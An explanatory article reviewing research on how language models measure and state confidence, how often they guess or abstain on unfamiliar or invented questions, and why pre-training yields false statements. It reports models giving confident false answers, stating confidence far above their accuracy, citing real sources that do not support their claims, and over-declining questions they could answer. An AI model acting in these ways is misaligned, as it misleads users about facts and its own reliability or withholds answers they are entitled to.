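# Language model confidence on unfamiliar questions and newly taught facts

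## What do "confidence" and "unfamiliar" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People use these models to look up facts, and the models often answer fluently about people, places and events they never learned about. Researchers study whether a model's confidence falls when it lacks the answer, and what happens when later training adds facts the model had missed. To do this, they need to measure the model's confidence as a number and establish, for each question, what the model knew beforehand.

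### How a model acquires and produces facts

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of these becomes the next token of the answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks a token other than the most probable one.

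Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. A model's parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage.

Supervised fine-tuning is a much shorter stage than pre-training, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It makes each answer more probable, whether or not the model learned the underlying fact in pre-training. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that people or other models write these answers, so the examples may contain facts that pre-training never supplied.

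In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Whether guessing scores better than declining to answer depends on the rule. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used one rule that gave +2 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and −3 for "I don't know", so a guess could never score worse than declining. They also used a rule that gave 0 for "I don't know", with the other scores unchanged. Under that rule, an answer with a chance *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is higher than the 0 for declining only when *p* exceeds 60%.

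### Token probabilities, stated numbers and probes

A model's confidence is an estimate of the chance that its answer is right. Researchers measure it using token probabilities, a number the model writes in its output, or a probe.

A language model computes a probability for each token it writes, so token probabilities are available for every answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here the cube root, 0.87. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) explain in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that this measure depends on how a claim is worded as well as on the claim itself. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question, but the model divides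 probability between them. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because a single letter stands for each option.

Stated confidence is what a model writes, such as "80%" or a phrase, when a user asks how sure it is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model its own earlier answer and asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Stated confidence can be measured without access to the model's internals, and it is what ordinary users see. It also depends heavily on how the user asks. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for a whole number from 0 to 100, and separately for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two sets of replies was 0.13,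 where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in more than a quarter of those cases the same model declined to answer the question when it would lose points for a wrong answer.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They ask the model many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the mark from the activations, leaving the model unchanged. In an early and influential version, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a trained output to a language model to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They distinguished this from "P(True)", the probability that the model assigns to a particular proposed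 answer being correct. Probes require access to the model's internals and a set of marked answers, and a probe predicts only what its training labels recorded. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, trained theirs to predict whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree with one another, not whether they would be right.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, which is called output consistency. This method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

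Token probability, stated confidence and a probe's estimate can differ on the same question. Suppose a user asks what a minor nineteenth-century botanist died of, and the model answers "pneumonia". The token probability might be 0.70, because few other words fit there as well. Asked how sure it is, the model might write "95%", as it does for most questions. A probe might give 0.20, because the activations resemble those on earlier questions that the model got wrong. These figures are invented, but measured gaps can be as wide. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with up to ten options each. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token-probability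 confidence on the same questions. On easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes higher than token-probability confidence and sometimes lower.

Token probabilities can also be a misleading measure of confidence. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The winner was Rod Steiger, but the model confidently named someone else. Over 784 questions, the average probability per token was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap. The five most confident wrong answers averaged near 0.95. Refusals also scored high because "I don't know" is made of predictable words, so its token probability doesn't indicate whether the model could have answered.

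Probes often predict a model's accuracy better than its stated confidence does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to a model's real accuracy, measured over 50 attempts per question, and another to its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with binned accuracy. The two probes' directions in the activations were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). So a model's activations can contain information about likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found a correlation of only 0.09 between raw stated confidence and their probe's output.

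Researchers have not settled whether token probabilities or stated numbers are the better guide. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons with opposite results and shows that the better guide can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. Anyone who claims that a model "is confident" therefore needs to specify which signal they are using. Most of the figures above come from small open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and the gaps may not be the same size in the largest systems.

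### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) turns this into one number. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

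ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared gap between each confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Zero is ideal for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, counting a tie as half a win. It is 0.5 if confidence does no better than a coin flip, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

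Take ten answers, six right and four wrong, and three imaginary models that gave these same answers with different confidence.

| Model | Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all | 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on four, 40% on two | 80% on one, 40% on three | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 99% on all | 95% on all | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

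Model A assigns 60% confidence to each of its ten answers, and six are right, so its calibration is perfect. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, because any cut-off keeps all ten or none. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

Model B is also perfectly calibrated, since four of its five answers at 80% are right and two of its five at 40%. But its confidence levels help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Of the 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has higher confidence in 12, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) ÷ 24 = 0.71.

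Model C's scores would be badly misleading if read as probabilities of being right, but a cut-off at 97% would keep all six right answers and no wrong ones. C is also easier to correct than A, because one can use a set of questions with known answers to replace each score with the accuracy observed at that level. This would not help A, because its scores do not vary.

Something close to model A occurs in practice. Ghosh and colleagues compared recalibrated confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.037 against 0.070) but a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). A constant forecast of 28% would have had a Brier score of 0.202. After recalibration, the stated confidences were mostly close to the average accuracy, and in nine of ten combinations of model and question set they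 never exceeded 50%. A low calibration error by itself is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the same warning about ECE in general in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, and add that its value changes with the choice of bins.

### Deciding that a fact is unknown to a model

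Pre-training text is too large, and often too secret, for anyone to check whether it included a given fact, and the model may not have learned the fact even if it did. Researchers therefore test the pre-trained model directly by asking it a question about the fact many times and counting the right answers.

Gekhman and colleagues built the most widely used scheme, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), for PaLM 2-S, a Google model. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of short, single-answer questions made from entries in the Wikidata database. For each question they wrote ten different "4-shot" prompts, which put four solved examples of the same kind before the question to show the model the format. The model gave one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers at temperature 0.5 to each prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question. SliCK assigns each question to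 a category based on which of these answers are correct.

| Category | Rule | Example, with the correct answer | Some of the model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten greedy answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes each time | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
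| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas | 36% |

"Known" covers the first three categories, so one lucky correct answer in 170 keeps a fact out of Unknown. The Unknown label held up well in a later check, where the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning on other questions. Using fewer than ten prompts made the label less reliable.

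The scheme can miss facts that a model knows. It accepts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, but when Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 rejected answers, they found that 10 were correct but worded differently, or more or less specific than the reference. The Benedict question shows how this can happen, because several American towns have that name. The ten prompts also vary only the solved examples, not the wording of the question. Mahaut and colleagues found that a model's confidence in a fact often changes when the question is rephrased, so a model that seems not to know a fact might answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

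Kang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the unfamiliarity score. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they prompted the pre-trained Llama 2 7B with a few solved examples and the question, then sampled 12 answers. The score is the number of wrong answers, from 0 to 12, and questions above a chosen threshold count as unfamiliar. This gives a graded scale, whereas SliCK uses categories. Because the score relies on 12 answers instead of SliCK's 170, it will more often miss a fact that the model rarely produces. Kadavath and colleagues likewise used the share of correct samples as the true value that P(IK) should predict.

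All these measures compare the model's answers with the correct one, while output consistency compares the answers with each other. A model that gives the same wrong answer 12 times is fully consistent but scores 12 for unfamiliarity. "Unknown" describes what a model can produce, so a model may be very confident about a fact it does not know.

A question can also be strange to a model because of its form. If fine-tuning covered only plain English questions, a request in an odd notation may produce nonsense even when the model knows the fact. Kang and colleagues separate this case from questions that look just like the fine-tuning examples but ask for something outside the model's pre-trained knowledge. In that second case, the model typically gives a plausible but false answer, which is much harder for a reader to spot. To isolate the second case, they draw their test questions from the same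 source as the fine-tuning questions, so the form stays the same and only the knowledge varies. From here on, "unfamiliar question" means an ordinary question about a fact that the pre-trained model cannot produce.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

"Hallucination" usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact. Some writers also use the word for a summary that contradicts its source document, but the research on unfamiliar questions concerns errors about the world. When PaLM 2-S, which never knew the correct answer, places Benedict in Louisiana, it hallucinates in the usual sense.

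Studies of fine-tuning often use the word "hallucination" more narrowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. For example, the model hallucinates in this sense if it named Ernest Holmes every time before fine-tuning and names somebody else afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues also call this factual forgetting, which is a clearer name. To measure it, they keep some HighlyKnown questions out of the fine-tuning data and check whether accuracy on them falls.

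"Forgetting" describes a model's answers. Gekhman and colleagues note that a fine-tuned model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact or may still encode it, and they count both cases as forgetting. The distinction between hallucination and forgetting also matters for remedies. "I don't know" is the best reply the model can give about Benedict, but the same reply about the founder of Science of Mind would leave out a fact that the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning.

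## How do current models behave when a question is beyond what they know?

When a model doesn't know an answer, as PaLM 2-S didn't know the location of Benedict, it can guess or abstain, which means declining to answer. Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess, and the most knowledgeable are not always the least likely to do so. Counting only right answers can't reveal this, so researchers have built tests that also count abstentions.

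### Guessing on hard factual questions

One such test, AA-Omniscience, comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed questions that were too easy or ambiguous. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no web search and are instructed in the prompt to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

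Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the reference answer for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Correct answers score +1, incorrect answers −1 and everything else 0. The index is the average score times 100, so it runs from −100 to 100:

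Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

Most tests give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score.

A separate figure, the hallucination rate, leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly:

Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This rate only approximates how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, because the test asks each question once and a single wrong reply is weak evidence of ignorance. A model can also lower its rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

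At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered more questions correctly than Claude 4.1 Opus (39% against 36%), but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. According to its current methodology, Artificial Analysis uses a revised set of 3,000 questions, version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy and adds new ones. Most models score lower on the revised set, so easier questions cannot explain the rise, though its scores aren't directly comparable with those from the launch. On 1 November 2026, the results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), showed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and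 Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The index is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so with a score of 46, the model answered 22 of every 100 questions incorrectly (68 − 46). It abstained or gave partly correct answers on the other 10. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 69%.

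For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If *c* is the number of correct answers per 100, the number of wrong answers is both *c* − 54 and 0.11 × (100 − *c*). Solving for *c* gives about 59 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. The rest of this table comes from the same calculation. Counts are per 100 questions and may not add up because of rounding.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
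|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier, mainly because it had the right answer to more questions. When it lacked the answer, it guessed more often than Claude 4.1 Opus did. Excluding partly correct answers, about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

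Which of the two models is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. They would tie if a wrong answer lost a little over half the points that a right answer earns. If a wrong answer lost three times the points that a right answer earns, Claude Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the page, 4%. Its index was outside the top three, which means it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

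Newer models do not always guess less than the ones they replace. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6% and accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the index stayed level.

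Google's models have changed the most. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest. A year later, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon had the two lowest rates on the page.

Larger models generally know more facts, but a model's size does not reliably predict how cautious it is. At launch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better index score than larger models in the Kimi K2 family because it guessed less.

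The scores above for recent Claude models include some replies from a different Claude model, because Anthropic's service can redirect messages that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions.

The instruction to abstain when unsure also matters. Ordinary users rarely write one, so these models may guess more often in everyday use.

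### Invented subjects and obscure ones

The questions in AA-Omniscience are about real facts, so a wrong answer could come from faulty recall as well as from guessing. Questions about things that do not exist avoid this problem, because any substantive answer is false.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, made up 62,411 subjects by recombining parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and parts of real conference names became "Methods in Intelligent Human". They dropped any name that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each reply abstained, and counted all other replies as hallucinations. Some of the names may exist outside Dolma. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, but removing those names did not change the findings.

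Six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated about twice as often when asked what something meant (33.4% of questions) as when asked whether it existed (16.2%). Asking what something means presupposes that it exists, and the models often answered as if it did. For example, when asked for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", Google's Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

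Larger and newer models showed the same gap. This table gives hallucination rates for some of them on smaller samples of invented terms and invented named things, such as events and places.

| Model | Does the term exist? | What does the term mean? | Does the named thing exist? | What does the name refer to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
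| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 10% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 9% | 31% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on both kinds of question about meaning. Larger models did not reliably do better either. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Extra training in a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, hallucinated on 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But SaulLM, a legal model built on Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral.

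A model can abstain from answering and still mislead the reader. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false or invented claims about related subjects in 11 of them.

People ask about obscure but real subjects more often than invented ones, and models may treat the two differently. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared them using short questions about artworks and research papers. Half of the questions concerned invented works, and half concerned real but little-known ones (art by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations). Both halves used the same question templates. The models tended to abstain on the invented works and give false answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure subject leaves some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it right,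 whereas an invented subject leaves none.

Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on questions about invented subjects and about rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma. The two rates had a correlation of 0.78 across 64 combinations of model, subject type and question type. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented subjects can stand in for rare ones in testing.

The two findings are compatible. A high correlation means that models that often decline questions about invented subjects also tend to decline questions about rare ones, but the two rates can still differ. A model could decline 80% of questions about invented subjects but only 40% of those about rare ones. The correlation also measures only whether models abstain, so an accurate description of a rare disease counts the same as a false one. A test on invented subjects can therefore help rank models by caution,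 but it may underestimate how often they make things up about obscure real subjects. Fan and colleagues used only 50 questions of each kind per field, so the size of the difference remains uncertain.

The studies also disagree on whether models decline more appropriately when they reason, writing out intermediate steps before answering. In Jung and Gonen's tests, when asked whether an invented subject existed, reasoning models mostly recognised that it didn't, but they fabricated more than most other models on the remaining questions. Yet GPT-OSS 20B fabricated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure subjects, while DeepSeek's models abstained less.

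### Web search and longer answers

Many products let a model search the web before it answers. This often helps with questions about invented subjects, because finding no results strongly suggests that the subject isn't real. It helps less with the details of real subjects.

The main part of HalluHard measures this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looks up and reads the source. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source does not exist or does not support the claim. This standard is stricter than AA-Omniscience's, because a true statement with the wrong citation also fails. On a sample of claims about research papers, the judge agreed with human annotators 97%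 of the time on whether the source was real and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

Averaged over the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without search and 30% with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, went from 54% to 38%. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure:

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source does not support the claim |
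|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28% | 74% |
| The same, with web search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| The same, with web search | 7% | 30% |

With search, the models cited few nonexistent sources, but they often attributed claims to real sources that did not contain them. This was partly because many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

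In the fields that required citations, the hallucination rate rose in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming the rate fell in later turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions becoming narrower.

These models date from late 2025. AA-Omniscience shows that guessing can change a lot in a year, so the rates for current models may be quite different.

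### Declining too often

A model can avoid every false answer by answering nothing. On AA-Omniscience, such a model would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0, which would have put it fourth out of 36 when the benchmark launched. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

AA-Omniscience cannot directly measure over-abstention, which is declining a question that the model could have answered. Gemini 4 Carbon left about 37% of questions unanswered or partly answered, but the scores do not show how many of these it would have answered correctly if required to answer. Its accuracy was about 9 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's. This gap might reflect less knowledge, more caution or both.

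Jung and Gonen checked whether models decline too often by asking the same questions about common subjects, which appeared at least 500 times in Dolma. Most of the models declined invented subjects far more often than common ones, so their caution was at least partly selective. But the models that did best on invented subjects (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also declined more questions about common subjects. Some of their success seems to come from a general tendency to decline rather than from recognising which subjects are invented.

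The results show a trade-off, but a weak one. Across the same 64 combinations, abstention on invented subjects had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare subjects but only 0.31 with abstention on common ones. If models abstained without any regard to how familiar the subject was, both correlations would be high.

Some refusals about common subjects were also reasonable. The questions came from fixed templates, such as "Where was 'X' discovered?", and a familiar scientific term may have no place of discovery. Jung and Gonen sorted the refusals by type and found that in a larger share of those about common subjects, the model acknowledged that the subject existed and declined only to give the requested detail. Counting every refusal about a common subject as over-abstention would exaggerate the problem.

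GPT-6 Astra had higher accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence that a model can guess less without losing right answers. But Astra may also have known more, which would hide some cases where it declined to state facts it knew. To measure this cleanly, researchers would need to establish in advance which facts each model knows, as SliCK does, and then count how many of them the finished model declines to state.

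### Stated probabilities on easy and hard questions

A model can answer and state a low probability that the answer is right, rather than decline. This is useful only if the stated probability is lower when the model is likely to be wrong.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 3.1. They published their analysis plan beforehand (preregistration), which limits the scope for choosing a favourable analysis afterwards. The models answered six sets of questions and stated a probability of being right for each answer. On average they stated 88% and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

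That average depends heavily on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, which they answered correctly 59% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident. Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

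Questions from different subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. It gives the model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the real probability for any guess. A guess for an 80-year-old man is nearly certain to be within 20 years, while a guess for a 25-year-old is very unlikely to be within one year.

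The models stated an average probability of 34.2% for the one-year range, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%. Their stated probability was higher for the wider range, as it should have been, but it rose by less than the real figure did.

Reasoning models did much better than the others:

| LifeEval result | Five reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
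| Average stated probability | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average real probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The last row is the slope of a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the best achievable probability. A model that always stated the same probability would have a slope of about 1, because its overconfidence would rise by the same amount as difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. A slope of 0 would mean that difficulty had no effect on overconfidence, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.05.

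Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect mainly to noise. If stated confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. On this account, questions about unknown facts should produce some of the worst overconfidence, because accuracy on them is close to zero.

LifeEval does not test that prediction, because the question itself shows how difficult it is. For example, a one-year range is clearly harder to hit than a 20-year range. But a question about an obscure botanist looks much like one about Darwin, so a model has to judge from its own knowledge which it can answer. The good results of reasoning models on LifeEval may therefore not carry over to questions about facts they don't know. Michael and colleagues also left out 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "I'm not sure",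 because their plan had no way to score them.

### Why pre-training produces some false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model fresh from pre-training will inevitably make some false statements if it is calibrated in a certain sense. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a private person's birthday, that a model can't work out from any rule or pattern. It applies even if the training text contains no errors.

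In the theorem, calibration describes the text a model generates, not its confidence in an answer. The definition groups together statements to which the model gives roughly the same probability. The model is calibrated if the total probability it assigns to each group matches how often the statements in that group occur in real text.

Suppose the training text consists of 100 statements, each giving one person's birthday. Eighty are about well-known people whose birthdays appear several times, and the other 20 are about people who appear only once. Since a fifth of the statements are about people who appear once, roughly a fifth of any further statements will probably be about people who have not appeared at all. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for estimating how much a sample leaves out.

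Suppose a model has seen 100 statements of people's birthdays in its training text, and about 20% of the birthday statements in real text are not among them. A calibrated model must generate unseen statements at the same rate, so they will make up about 20% of its output. If it knows the names of these people but not their dates of birth, it must pick from 365 possible dates, and nearly every pick will be wrong. Almost 20% of the statements it generates will therefore be false. The model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 100 statements it has seen, but then it would give no probability to the unseen ones and would not be calibrated.

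In general, and with high probability, the theorem gives a lower bound:

Rate of false statements ≥ share of training statements whose fact appears once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as plausible falsehoods increasingly outnumber the truths missing from it. Facts that appear once in the training text provide an estimate of the error rate, but the model's false statements are mostly about facts that never appeared there. The model may correctly reproduce a fact that appeared once.

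The theorem does not explain errors on arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer, or on facts that appear many times in the training data, so something else must cause a model to invent the title of a famous book. The theorem covers statements that a model generates freely, so it does not predict scores on a test such as AA-Omniscience, where the questions are hard by design.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a finished model that rarely makes false statements. Later training can move probability from invented birthdays to "I don't know", though this makes the model a less faithful imitation of its training text. This is why Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate of 4% is consistent with the theorem. But to say "I don't know" only for the birthdays it doesn't know, a model's internal state must differ in some way between people it knows about and people it doesn't.

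## Does a model register internally that it does not recognise a subject?

In several language models, the activations at a person's name depend on whether the model can recall facts about that person, even before it writes any of the answer. Researchers have changed models' replies by altering this signal, but it is less clear how much the signal affects replies in ordinary use.

### Features for known and unknown names

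Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of whether a model recognises a subject. They studied two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They took thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the pre-trained model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels apply to whole subjects, whereas SliCK labels single facts.

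They examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as positive sentiment.

Ferrando and colleagues recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. In these sentences the name comes before the words that specify the fact, so the features at that point can't depend on what the sentence goes on to ask. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

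Separation score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. To find general features, they ranked the features by their worst score across the four kinds of subject and excluded any that were often active on ordinary text.

The best unknown-name feature is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men". Gemma 2 2B processes each token through a stack of 26 layers. Separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off, and the most general features were in the middle layers. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, later tested the two best features in Gemma 2 2B on 800 names. The AUROC was 0.87 for the known-name feature, in layer 13, and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature, in layer 15.

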